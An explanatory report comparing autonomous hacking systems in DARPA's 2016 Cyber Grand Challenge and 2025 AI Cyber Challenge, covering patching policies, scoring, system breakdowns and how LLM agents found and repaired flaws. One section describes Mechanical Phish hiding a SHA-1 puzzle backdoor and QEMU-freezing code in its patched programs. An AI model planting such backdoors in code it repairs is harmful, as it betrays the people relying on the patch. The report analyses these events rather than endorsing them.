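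The choice was based on an estimate that rivals would exploit about 70% of the programs, roughly the share that entrants had crashed in the qualifying round. In the example above, a 70% chance of exploitation would make patching worth 486 points per program. The policy would have been reasonable in a contest with that many attacks, but rivals exploited only about a third as many programs as estimated.

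Mechanical Phish submitted its preferred patch in a program's second round, unless it had an exploit ready. Then it waited one round so that the exploit could run against unpatched rivals. If the patched program's measured availability fell below about 85%, a threshold the team had guessed, Mechanical Phish restored the original program and never patched it again.

Mechanical Phish normally installed its protections even when no one had attacked the program and it had found no flaw. Most of what it did therefore doesn't fit the description given by DARPA's program manager, Mike Walker, whom DARPA (2016) quoted as amazed by how fast the machines "fielded patches in response" to attacks.

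The policy was meant to take each program offline for one round, plus another for each patch withdrawn. Programs were offline for longer than that because the component that chose patches and the component that submitted them sometimes got out of sync. Mechanical Phish then submitted different versions of the same program in different rounds, and each one caused more downtime.

In Team Shellphish's simulations, waiting to patch a program until after Mechanical Phish's own attack would have raised its score to 271,506 points, 1,464 more than Mayhem's winning total. Mayhem's policy was similar in that it also used the machine's own success against a program as a sign that others would succeed. The simulations assume the other machines would have acted exactly as they did, so such a small margin doesn't establish that Mechanical Phish would have won.

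Xandra had a central controller that decided when to submit a patch and when to roll one back. It probably patched many programs that nobody exploited, although Team Shellphish guessed that it patched only after detecting an attack. Davidson's figures show that Xandra lost 13,441 points, the equivalent of 67 rounds offline, on the 62 programs that nobody exploited. Some of that loss must have come from slower performance rather than downtime.

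Xandra still did far better than Mechanical Phish, which lost nearly twice as much on the same programs. Both machines stopped many attacks. Rivals broke into 12 of Mechanical Phish's programs and 14 of Xandra's, the two lowest counts among the finalists. Xandra lost less mainly because it kept its programs more available.

### Copying a rival's patch

A machine that downloaded a rival's patched program was allowed to install it as its own. Team Shellphish prepared for this by hiding a backdoor in every program it patched. When the program received a particular four-byte message, it replied with one of 524,288 possible numbers. To get in, an attacker had to send back a value whose SHA-1 hash had that number as its first 32 bits. SHA-1 is a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

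Finding such a value takes about 4.3 billion guesses on average, too many for a PoV that had to finish within 10 seconds, but Team Shellphish could work out all the answers beforehand. A rival that copied the program would have installed a weakness that only Mechanical Phish could easily use. Ordinary functional tests would have missed the backdoor because it stayed inactive without the secret message.

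No finalist's account mentions a machine installing a rival's patched program, so the backdoor may never have affected a rival. The accounts also don't show whether any machine tried to copy a patch and gave up. Mechanical Phish still deliberately put a vulnerability into every program it patched, and relied on opponents being unable to solve the puzzle.

The patched programs also contained fake flaws to waste rivals' time and code that froze QEMU, a common tool for running binaries under analysis. DARPA used QEMU in its display for the audience, which froze when DARPA tried to show an attack on one of these programs.

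### Why Mayhem stalled and still won

Around the middle of the final, Mayhem stopped submitting patches and PoVs on time, though accounts disagree on exactly when. Team Shellphish put Mayhem's last successful attack in round 49, fuzyll wrote that Mayhem did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds, and *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reported a crash more than halfway through. Mayhem's team described a gradual slowdown, which would explain the differences.

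Nighswander told Vamosi that officials later informed the team that Mayhem had been sending updates for rounds that were already over. In round 60, for example, it might submit an update for round 58, which DARPA's server would reject. Data arrived faster than Mayhem could process it, so the backlog kept growing. Near the end, the server accepted one submission that was about 10 rounds old because the program it was for was still in play.

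The team never established the cause. Nighswander suggested a failed disk in the main database machine. Ned Williamson, another member, suspected a fault that appeared only after many hours, because the team had never run Mayhem for that long. DARPA's practice sessions gave teams little chance to catch this kind of problem because they lasted about half an hour, or five rounds, while the final had 96.

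During the final, the team could see only Mayhem's network traffic, temperature and power consumption, which suggested that it was still running under heavy load. The team asked to reboot it. DARPA paused the game to investigate, found no fault in the hardware it had supplied or in the contest system, and refused. Walker said full autonomy sometimes means that "autonomous systems fail".

Mechanical Phish had a fault similar to Mayhem's. One of its components tried to download all the recorded network traffic every minute, so the machine analyzed traffic from only the first 15 rounds. An engineer with access could probably have fixed this quickly.

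Mayhem won because it had built a large lead and because the scoring rules penalized inactivity only lightly. By fuzyll's round-by-round scores, it was 9,544 points ahead of Xandra at the end of round 49. Over the remaining 46 rounds, Xandra gained only 1,538 points on it, about 33 per round. Mechanical Phish made nearly half of its successful attacks in that period but still fell another 2,120 points behind the stalled Mayhem.

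The stall did weaken Mayhem's security. Team Shellphish counted 54 successful attacks on Mayhem's programs in the first 49 rounds and 106 in the rest of the game, compared with 34 on Xandra's over the same later period. Mayhem lost roughly 10,600 points to those 106 attacks. But it lost nothing to downtime or faulty new patches, while Xandra's losses from these offset most of the advantage it gained from attacking and defending. On a real network, 106 break-ins could do far more harm than the downtime needed to prevent them.

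### Mayhem against human teams

Mayhem's prize included a place in the DEF CON capture-the-flag game, which began the day after the final. LegitBS had given the game the same structure as the Cyber Grand Challenge so that the winning machine could take part. According to Computerworld, observers did not expect Mayhem to do well.

Mayhem finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points. The human team just above it scored 73,368, and Brumley writes that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. PPP, Carnegie Mellon's hacking team, won with 113,555 points. Several people belonged to both PPP and the group that built Mayhem.

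The narrow gap at the bottom is weak evidence that Mayhem was nearly as good as those teams. In a game built like the Cyber Grand Challenge, even an idle team probably earned many points, which would have compressed the scores. Davidson concluded that human teams beat the machines easily.

Mayhem could still do some things that people could not. Brumley reports that PPP's players once suspected a line of code was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to exploit it, while Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second. He credits Mayhem's ability to keep track of a complicated program state, and says people have better intuition and are better at inventing new kinds of attack.

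Shellphish also entered its human team and let Mechanical Phish work alongside it. The machine recorded how its teammates used a program and fed those interactions to its fuzzer, which could then reach code it could not reach alone. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from Mechanical Phish working from human input. The combined team finished tenth with 78,044 points. These results cover only finding and exploiting flaws, and the published accounts do not show how well Mayhem's patches held up against human attackers.

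### What the machines decided during the game

The target programs were new to the machines, so they had to find the inputs, locate the flaws and generate the patched binaries themselves. They also allocated their own computing power. Mayhem gave more to programs in which it kept finding bugs, and Mechanical Phish canceled less important tasks to make room for urgent ones.

The systems' designers had already decided what counted as a flaw and what a repair could look like. Brumley writes that a machine looks only for the kinds of vulnerability that people have programmed it to find. Mechanical Phish could turn four types of crash into exploits, using techniques its designers had written for each type, and it chose its defenses from a fixed list. Designers also wrote the rules for selecting a patch and for withdrawing one that performed badly.

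Mayhem had the most freedom over deployment, because it weighed evidence about each program before deciding whether to patch it. Mechanical Phish's designers had made that decision for every program in advance. Their system only chose among the versions it had built, delayed a patch by a round if it had an exploit, and reverted to the original if the patched version measured poorly. It could not revise the estimate that rivals would exploit 70% of the programs, so it kept patching new ones by default even though attacks were much rarer than its designers had expected.

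## The 2025 final: rules, results and systems that stopped working

An idle machine would have come third in the 2016 final but scored zero in the 2025 final, where every point came from something a system submitted. The 2025 rules had no availability score, so there was no reason to leave a known flaw unpatched. Breakdowns also hurt a system's score more under the new rules. Mayhem stalled in 2016 and still won, but a 2025 system that stopped earned nothing from challenges released afterward.

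### Real projects with planted flaws

DARPA scheduled the scored round to open on June 26, 2025, six weeks before it announced the winners. The organizers released the challenges over 143 hours in seven batches, which Zhang and colleagues call phases. Of the 53 challenges, 48 counted toward the score, and the other five came without harnesses.

The 48 scored challenges came from 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The projects ranged in size from the image library libexif, with 16,000 lines of code, to Wireshark, with 4.9 million. The challenges contained 63 planted vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organizers wrote most of these by hand, modeling them on old flaws but avoiding direct copies, since the originals might have been in a language model's training data.

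In the 16 full-scan challenges, a system had 12 hours to search an entire code base. In the 32 delta-scan challenges, it had six hours to examine a recent change to the code, and only flaws that the change had introduced or exposed counted. DARPA's guide gives the example of a configuration change that switches on old, flawed code, allowing attackers to reach the flaw.

Delta scans imitate what happens when a developer proposes new code, but the contest's changes were artificial in that their size showed whether they contained a planted flaw. Changes with planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while those without ranged from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. Nothing suggests that any system exploited this difference.

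Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for commercial language models. If a system overspent either budget, its later submissions did not count. During the round, systems could connect only to the contest's server, approved language models and whatever they needed to build and run the challenges.

### Points, deadlines and accuracy

A PoV was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. The value fell steadily to half by the deadline:

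points = full value × (0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time)).

A system could also earn up to 1 point by judging whether a bug report was correct. The organizers sent out 13 reports, eight correct and five false, in SARIF, a standard format for warnings from code-analysis tools. Each report named a suspected flaw and its location but included no PoV.

The last source of points was the bundle, a system's claim that some combination of PoV, patch and report concerned the same vulnerability. Linking a PoV to its patch earned half their combined value. Linking a PoV to a report added 1 point, and linking a patch to a report added 2. If any link was wrong, the whole bonus became a deduction.

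If a system sends a PoV one hour into a delta scan and the patch an hour later, the PoV earns 2 × (0.5 + 5/12) = 1.83 points and the patch earns 6 × (0.5 + 4/12) = 5. A correct bundle adds half of 6.83, or 3.42, for a total of 10.25. A vulnerability without a report could earn at most 12 points, only 2 of them for finding the flaw.

DARPA then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier,

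1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r was the share of the system's submissions that were accurate, leaving out those that DARPA treated as neutral. The multiplier was 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999 at 90% accuracy, 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375 at 50% and 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.8704 at 40%. Duplicate PoVs did not lower r, but a redundant second patch for the same flaw did.

Under this formula, an occasional wrong guess barely lowered a system's score. A system that had submitted a correct PoV, patch and bundle for one flaw would have three accurate submissions and at most 12 points. Adding a wrong patch would reduce r to 75% and the multiplier to 0.996, lowering the score by 0.05 points. A correct patch for a second flaw would earn at least 3 points, so the guess was worth making even with a 2% chance of success. The penalty grew with repeated wrong guesses, and nine wrong patches would reduce r to 25% and take away nearly 4 of the system's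 12 points.

This penalty resembled the cost of wasting a reviewer's time, whereas the 2016 availability score had resembled the cost of breaking a running service.

### The final scores

The table lists each team's points after accuracy penalties, from Zhang and colleagues, and the share of its submissions that were accurate, from the award slides. Carney, DARPA's program manager for the contest, presented those slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

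| Place | Team | PoVs | Patches | Report assessments | Bundles | Total | Accurate submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | 91% |
| 2 | Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | 89% |
| 3 | Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | 44% |
| 4 | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | 54% |
| 5 | Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | 95% |
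| 6 | 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | 89% |
| 7 | Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 43% |

Accuracy decided second place, which was worth $3 million, compared with $1.5 million for third. Theori led Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0 before penalties, but Theori lost 16.3 points to the accuracy multiplier and Trail of Bits lost only 0.6, so Trail of Bits finished second. Before DARPA released the data, Trail of Bits (2025) wrote that it believed accuracy was a determining factor in its placing.

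The penalty depended on how a team's errors were spread across the challenges. Team Atlanta, in its account of the final, applied the formula to Theori's overall accuracy of 44.4% and got a multiplier of about 0.90, a loss of nearly 10%. DARPA applied the formula to each challenge separately, and Theori lost 7.2%. The Fuzzing Brain team lost 8.1%, although its overall accuracy of 54% would imply less than 5%. Zhang and colleagues found that both teams had sent bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges.

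Of the 99 bundles, 91 were correct. The systems were less reliable at judging reports. 42-b3yond-6ug did best and judged 10 of the 13 correctly. Team Atlanta's system assessed eight and confirmed two false ones because it matched them to PoVs for other flaws.

### DARPA's totals and the later counts

At the award ceremony, Carney reported that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA later corrected the number planted to 63, the figure Zhang and colleagues also use. The numbers found and patched did not change, so the shares rose to 86% and 68%. DARPA's corrected press release still says in one place that teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but the 43 patched were 68% of those planted and 80% of those found.

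Both totals combine the results of seven systems, because a flaw counted as found or patched if any one system succeeded. A single system did much less. Team Atlanta's system correctly linked 34 patches to PoVs, Trail of Bits' linked 19 and Theori's linked 16, and these counts may include patches for real vulnerabilities. An organization that installed only one system should not expect it to repair two-thirds of the flaws.

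DARPA reported that systems in the final took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, compared with two hours in the 2024 semifinal. It also said that semifinal systems had found only 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Better systems explain only part of the improvement. lkmidas recalls that semifinal budgets were hundreds of times smaller, and a semifinal system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself.

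The counts of real vulnerabilities differ more. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java. One of the six was in systemd, a Linux system software project whose maintainers had independently found and patched it. The systems supplied patches for 11 of the 18, all in Java, and produced three of these patches without a PoV. Zhang and colleagues, working later from the contest's database, count 25 zero-days in 10 projects, 12 of them patched. OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's open-source security group, reports that Ada Logics, the security firm that handled the reports to maintainers, reproduced and confirmed 27 issues.

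No published account explains why these numbers differ. DARPA's count came first, while disclosure to the maintainers was still under way, so later checks may have added vulnerabilities to the total. The three counts may also be based on different rules for deciding when two crashes come from the same flaw.

The zero-days were real, but many were probably not very dangerous. Most of the 15 Java zero-days in Zhang and colleagues' list could let an attacker crash a program by exhausting its memory or overflowing its stack. Four of the 10 C zero-days were signed integer overflows, which sanitizers report as errors but attackers can't necessarily exploit. A heap overflow in curl and a stack overflow in Wireshark, also on the list, are potentially more serious.

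DARPA's press release gives a cost of about $152 "per competition task", but Carney's slide defines the figure as the cost of one success, meaning a PoV, patch, assessment or bundle. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 per success, they would have had about 2,360 successes. Their points correspond to at most about 700 scoring submissions, because a scoring PoV earned at least 1 point, a patch at least 3 and an assessment at least 0.5. The $152 figure therefore probably counts duplicate PoVs, which were valid but earned no extra points.

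Each scoring submission cost more than $500 on average. DARPA compared this figure with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A complete repair cost more. Team Atlanta spent $103,300, or about $3,000 for each of its 34 correctly linked patches. That is still within the range of bug bounties, and it includes a patch.

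### Systems that stopped working

The scores reflect how long each system kept running as well as how well it found and repaired flaws. Trail of Bits' Buttercup gained no points after phase 3, and Theori's RoboDuck gained none after phase 4. The activity logs they sent to the organizers end at the same times. The logs are incomplete because teams chose what to upload, but together with the scores they make it fairly certain that both systems stopped running.

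The reason is unknown, but overspending is unlikely, since Trail of Bits used only $18,500 of its computing budget and $21,100 of its language-model budget, and Theori used $20,300 and $11,500. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that RoboDuck may have had trouble with the Wireshark challenges before it stopped.

The causes of several other failures are better established:

- Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single planted flaw, then exhausted its computing resources and crashed. It finished with 9.6 points.
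- 42-b3yond-6ug's system, BugBuster, earned the second-highest PoV score but only 14.2 points for patches. The team traced this to a bug in the part of the system that submitted them.
- Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, was unavailable on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for reading Microsoft Office files. These challenges held seven of the 23 planted Java flaws.
- Shellphish's system, Artiphishell, missed challenges because of a configuration problem.

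BugBuster's bug probably had the largest effect on the ranking. Trail of Bits earned 1.93 patch points for every PoV point. At that rate, 42-b3yond-6ug would have earned about 135 patch points and finished second with about 226 points, even without extra bundles. At Shellphish's rate of 1.14, it would have finished fourth with about 170. If its patches were about as good as either rival's, the bug lowered the team by at least two places.

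lkmidas, who was the team's main tester, had described the likely source of the trouble hours before the results came out. DARPA settled its rules on duplicate patches only after the third practice round. The team then added two components to decide which patches to submit. They tested each patch against PoVs for other suspected flaws, and if two patches each stopped the other's PoV, they treated them as duplicates and submitted only one. The team finished this code very close to the deadline, and lkmidas called testing it a nightmare. It is likely, though not established, that the bug was in one of these components. The team's guiding principle had been to keep the system simple and stable.

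Atlantis's failure on Apache POI lost Team Atlanta fewer points. Several other systems found flaws there, but none patched any, so Team Atlanta mostly missed out on PoV points. This may explain why Theori outscored Team Atlanta at finding Java flaws, 31.6 points to 27.0. Most of the Java challenges came early, when nearly all the systems were still running, so the Java scores are the better guide to ability.

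The breakdowns explain much of the margin of victory. Zhang and colleagues found that Team Atlanta was already visibly ahead late in phase 2 but built most of its lead afterward, as rival systems stopped working. They list 63 planted flaws, of which the organizers released 47 in the first two phases, seven in phase 3 and nine later. If Trail of Bits had handled those last nine and their related reports perfectly, it would have gained at most 123 points. That would have left it about 50 short of first place, unless it had also found real vulnerabilities that every other system missed. So if Buttercup, the Trail of Bits system, worked normally until the end of phase 3, its breakdown alone did not decide who won.

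The order of second and third place is much less certain. Trail of Bits finished only 8.7 points ahead of Theori, and each team missed challenges worth more than 100 points. Nobody can tell which would have finished ahead if both systems had kept running.

DARPA had tried to prevent such breakdowns by allowing much longer practice than in 2016. The finalists had three unscored rounds in April, May and June, each lasting several days and run without human access, which exposed many faults. In the first, according to lkmidas, BugBuster's fuzzers stopped halfway because they had saved so many inputs that compressing the files took too long. The system also found crashes faster than it could check them. In the second, it hit language-model providers' rate limits, and some of its components lost contact with one another when the message queue between them crashed.

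Team Atlanta put reliability first and built several bug-finding systems that shared as little as possible, so that a fault in one would not stop the others. Its full system, Atlantis, was still nearly submitted with a serious bug. Atlantis was supposed to leave harness code unpatched, and it recognized harness files by the word "fuzz" in their paths. A few hours before the deadline, the team discovered that the organizers had been putting "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects, which would have made Atlantis skip every patch in them. The team fixed the bug in time and later found that no project in the final had such a name, so the bug would have done no harm.

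A system that stops working leaves the software unchanged, which is a safer failure than installing a bad patch. The failure is also easier to correct outside a contest, where an engineer can notice that the system has stopped and restart it. But if nobody notices, a maintainer who receives no reports from a system like BugBuster or Atlantis may conclude that the code has no flaws, when the system has failed to examine it or to submit its patches.

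### How much ordinary fuzzing could find

Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the planted flaws an ordinary fuzzer could find without a language model. They used a fuzzer from Team Atlanta's published code, ran it only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, and gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours. They repeated this three times and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it.

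The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws (54%). It found 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Many Java flaws required carefully structured input, and others caused timeouts or exhausted memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The organizers had also made many of the C flaws in some projects, including Wireshark, easy to find because they wanted to test patching and the handling of duplicates.

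Zhang and colleagues conclude from this and a similar test of simple patching tools that a system reliably applying standard techniques would have ranked in the top three, but they did not build one. Unlike the finalists' systems, their fuzzer did not have to choose among up to 50 harnesses, share its budget between challenges or keep running for six days. The patching tools, which used a language model, were given a working PoV for every flaw and together correctly repaired 36 of the 63 flaws.

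A rough calculation suggests the conclusion is plausible but not certain. Suppose the hypothetical system finds the 34 flaws and repairs 57% of them, the patching tools' overall rate. It then has 19 complete repairs worth up to 12 points each and 15 further PoVs worth up to 2 each, for a maximum of 258 points. Beating Theori's 210.7 would require an average of 82% of full value, so a typical submission would have to arrive within a little over two hours of the start of a six-hour challenge. The system would do better if easily found flaws are also easy to repair, and worse if it submitted many wrong patches.

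Third place was also easier to reach than it would otherwise have been, because Theori's and Trail of Bits' systems had both stopped early. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much reliability was worth in this final than of how advanced the systems were. The authors have some stake in the question, since they include members of Team Atlanta, whose system kept running, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped organize the contest.

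The finalists together found 32 of the 34 flaws the fuzzer could reach, but individual systems missed many of them for mundane reasons. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up 455 megabytes each, which filled some systems' disks or memory. One flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second run of the same input. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that ran it only once discarded a valid PoV. An integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d required a particular sanitizer, which only Trail of Bits' system used successfully. The network tool shadowsocks had five planted overflows in one function, and systems that grouped crashes by function mistook them for a single flaw.

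### Flaws that the fuzzer missed

The finalists also found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer could not, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where the systems could read the recent change and work out an input that would reach it. Some inputs had to follow a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form or a spreadsheet that made the program contact another server. Others had to pass through URL decoding or decompression before they reached the flaw, so a random change would usually ruin the input.

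Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models. Nearly all the teams already used the kind of parallel fuzzing that Zhang's group had tested, and only a few added advanced fuzzing methods that did not involve a language model. The group's best evidence comes from the Fuzzing Brain team, which combined basic parallel fuzzing with inputs written by language models and still found several flaws that the fuzzer had missed. However, the logs are too incomplete to trace most discoveries to one technique. Five teams also started their fuzzers with inputs they had collected before the contest, which may account for some of the 22.

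The planted flaws may have been easier to recognize than those in ordinary software. curl's maintainer wrote in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) that the ones in curl were "rather straight forward and not hidden or deeply layered", but that other projects might have had harder ones. The maintainer suspected the real difficulty was separating the planted flaws from all the other possible problems that analysis tools report. One company's tool had recently listed more than 600 possible problems in curl.

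Every finalist and the fuzzer failed to trigger the same two of the six flaws planted in curl. Triggering them required working backward through encryption or similar calculations to find the right input, and the language models repeatedly got the calculations wrong. Even when an expert can spot a flaw by reading the code, finding an input that triggers it may be hard.

Systems missed other flaws because easier ones blocked their fuzzers. One harness for the Java library PDFBox led to six planted flaws, four that caused timeouts and two that exhausted memory. Once a system had found one of the timeouts, its fuzzers kept hitting it and never reached some of the others. Repairing the first flaw and continuing the search on the repaired code would have removed the obstacle, but no system tried this during the final.

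## What the 2025 systems left to language models

All seven systems in the 2025 final combined language models with conventional tools such as fuzzers, compilers and sanitizers, but their designers divided the work differently. Most used the models as agents, programs in which a language model chooses an action, such as searching the code or running a test, and uses the result to choose the next one. A system's autonomy depends on which choices its designers left to the models rather than fixing in ordinary code.

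### One flaw's path through Atlantis

*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025), Team Atlanta's account of its winning system, describes a flaw in the web server nginx on which the team tested its patching agents. The flaw is a double free in the code that handles Prefer, an optional line in a browser's request. A request should contain at most one such line. If it contains three, nginx stores the first, frees that memory when it reads the second but keeps the old address, and frees the same memory again when it reads the third. nginx was not among the projects in the final, but the example shows how the version of Atlantis entered there would have handled such a flaw.

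Fixed rules would have governed the start of work on each project. A manager program built the project and gave it a share of the remaining money. It reserved $500 of the model budget for judging bug reports over the whole contest, then gave a quarter of each project's share to patching and split the rest equally between two bug-finding modules.

Fuzzers and models then searched in parallel for a crashing input. For C projects, Atlantis ran three conventional fuzzers and shared useful inputs among them. Models also contributed inputs, often by writing short Python programs that generated them. A fuzzer would rarely produce three well-formed Prefer lines by chance, whereas a model that had read the code could try them directly. In the final, the module with the largest model budget produced 84 of the 118 Atlantis PoVs that passed the organizers' automatic check. That module also ran fuzzers,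 so it's unclear from this figure how much the models contributed.

Atlantis used exit codes, rather than the judgment of its fuzzers or language models, to decide whether an input revealed a flaw. It ran the input in a copy of the organizers' environment, where a code of 1 or 77 meant a sanitizer error, 70 a timeout and 71 exhausted memory. In a delta scan, the older code also had to run the same input without any of these errors. Atlantis then compared the functions running at the time of the crash with those in earlier crashes. If the crash seemed new, the patching module tested its existing patches against it. If one of them stopped the crash, the module treated the flaw as already repaired.

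For a new flaw, a language model decided what had gone wrong and how to change the code. Atlantis ran eight patching agents on four machines, six of its own and two open-source coding tools. One of them, MultiRetrieval, started from the crash log and let the model choose whether to look up more code or write a patch. It tested each patch, returned the result to the model and stopped after 10 tests.

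On the nginx flaw, the agents kept writing a one-line patch that cleared the old address. This dealt with the symptom the sanitizer had reported, but nginx still treated the malformed request as valid. The intended repair also rejects the request and returns an error. Team Atlanta therefore built an agent called Vincent. Before writing a patch, Vincent asks a model to list in plain English what the program must always do. For nginx, the list included handling errors consistently when a request contains invalid lines. No conventional tool checked whether such a list was right, so Vincent still relied on a model's judgment of what the software was for.

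Team Atlanta used conventional tests to decide whether a patch was acceptable. Its agents ran the usual build, PoV and functional tests. The patching module's main program then repeated the build and the PoV test, and rejected any patch that edited a harness or anything other than source code. The team also told its agents not to delete features or hide errors, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules can't easily detect patches that do either.

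If several language-model agents wrote acceptable patches, Atlantis sent DARPA the first to arrive. Team Atlanta considered having a model choose the best one, but early patches earned more points and waiting for every agent risked stalling the system.

### Why Atlantis ran eight agents

Kim and colleagues justify the variety of agents by noting that "LLMs do not operate in a principled or predictable manner". The best agent varied from task to task. Team Atlanta called this unpredictability "creativity" and added that combining agents works only if there is a way to check whether their answers are correct.

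The best support comes from 22 flaws that the team collected after finishing the agents. MultiRetrieval produced an acceptable patch for 20 of them, and other agents repaired the remaining two. Aider, an open-source tool and one of the simplest of the eight agents, repaired one of those two.

The final provides weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues point out that Atlantis produced acceptable patches for 42 flaws, while MultiRetrieval, the best single agent, managed 29. But Atlantis stopped trying agents on a flaw once one had succeeded, and according to the logs, MultiRetrieval attempted only 36. They also credit an agent called Martian as the only one to repair a flaw in shadowsocks, although their results list no attempts by other agents. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the other agents added.

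### Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain

Trail of Bits gave models much narrower tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe its system, Buttercup, as a set of fixed workflows that called on models only where conventional tools fell short. Buttercup searched for flaws with ordinary fuzzers, and models wrote programs to generate the fuzzers' starting inputs. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison of the seven teams published just before the results, explains that the models supplied "semantically aware inputs that traditional mutational fuzzing struggles with", such as database commands and file paths.

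Buttercup divided patching among agents that worked in a set order. One identified the root cause, a second chose a strategy and a third wrote the patch. If an attempt failed, a fourth worked out why and advised the others. Buttercup's developer, Trail of Bits, called this "separation of concerns". The company also avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it judged cheaper ones good enough for well-defined subtasks.

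Theori took nearly the opposite approach. Its system, RoboDuck, kept a list of suspected bugs, thousands of which came from a conventional code-analysis tool. Language models filtered the list, partly using the probabilities they assigned to their own answers. One agent then looked for an input that reached the suspicious code, and another tried to turn that input into a crash. A patching agent could use another agent to answer questions about the source code.

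RoboDuck depended on agents more than any other finalist did, though it also ran fuzzers. It could produce PoVs "without fuzzing, symbolic execution, or related techniques". Theori (2025) called this ability unique among the finalists, but the Fuzzing Brain team's own account shows that FuzzingBrain's models had it too. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* presents test runs in which RoboDuck received only a code repository and nobody chose or ranked the bugs for it. Theori picked these examples from more than 100 gigabytes of logs, so they show what the agents could do but not how often they did it.

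Even this design required people to plan the work. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) advises developers to break up the task, choose tools carefully and adapt to each model. In its collection of test runs, Theori conceded that building such agents is "still a complicated task with a lot of human effort involved".

FuzzingBrain gave models many independent attempts within a simple framework. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 strategies, 10 for finding PoVs and 13 for patching, each in its own script. In the basic PoV strategy, a model read the recent code change and the harness, then wrote a Python program that created one input. FuzzingBrain ran the input. If nothing crashed, it gave the model the result, often including which lines of code had run, and prompted it for another input. By default, it moved to the next model on a list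 of five after five failures. The team switched models because "individual models often excel at distinct categories of vulnerability patterns".

The patching strategies differed mainly in how they chose which functions might be faulty. One assumed that every function in the recent change was faulty, another let a model choose, and a third combined the two lists. FuzzingBrain also used models to decide whether crashes at different places in the code came from the same flaw. Three models compared the two crashes, and the system treated them as the same flaw if two of the three agreed. Atlantis used fixed rules for this decision.

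In the practice rounds, FuzzingBrain's language models found nearly all its proofs of vulnerability (PoVs), and its conventional fuzzer found only one or two. That comparison favors the models because the team had deliberately kept the fuzzer basic. Sheng and colleagues thought they had probably missed flaws by not using other fuzzers.

Spending on models is a poor guide to how much work a system left to them. Buttercup, which gave its models narrow subtasks, spent nearly twice as much on them as RoboDuck did, although RoboDuck ran longer. Buttercup's models processed 12.8 billion input tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 2.1 billion for RoboDuck's. 42-b3yond-6ug built BugBuster's search around conventional fuzzing, spent only $1,100 on models and still came second on PoVs.

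The PoV scores suggest that the model-centered designs helped with Java flaws. RoboDuck earned 31.6 points for Java flaws and 22.7 for C flaws, and FuzzingBrain earned 29.7 and 22.6. Every other system scored more on C than on Java, as expected, since most of the planted flaws were in C. BugBuster, for example, earned 49.1 points on C and 21.1 on Java. The pattern fits the finding that ordinary fuzzers do badly on Java.

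Breakdowns explain part of the pattern, because most of the Java challenges came early and both RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain stopped submitting partway through. They probably don't explain all of it, since Buttercup stopped before RoboDuck did and still scored more on C than on Java.

### Patching a flaw without proof

A patch written without a PoV depends heavily on a model's judgment, because no crash shows where the flaw is or whether it exists. Zhang and colleagues found that three of the seven systems could write such patches: RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse's system. All three delayed submitting them, which gave their bug-finding tools time to produce a PoV first.

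- RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes and took into account how well its PoV-based patches had done. Trail of Bits, drawing on podcast interviews, reported that Theori allowed up to two speculative patches for each patch backed by a PoV.
- FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed without a PoV, then sent at most three patches per challenge.
- Lacrosse's system waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. According to Trail of Bits, it relied on agreement among models and a calculated confidence level.

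The delays reduced scores only slightly. In a six-hour challenge, a correct patch was worth 6 points at the start, 5.6 after 45 minutes, 4.5 after three hours and 3.25 with half an hour left.

The penalty for wrong guesses was also small. Suppose FuzzingBrain had submitted only three no-PoV patches on a challenge, all at the halfway mark. If one was correct, its accuracy would have been one-third and its multiplier 1 − (2/3)⁴ = 0.80, so it would have earned 3.6 points. If all three were wrong, it would have scored zero, the same as if it had submitted nothing. Theori's two-to-one limit carried slightly more risk because it put existing points at stake, but two wrong patches would take only about 0.3 points from a full 12-point repair.

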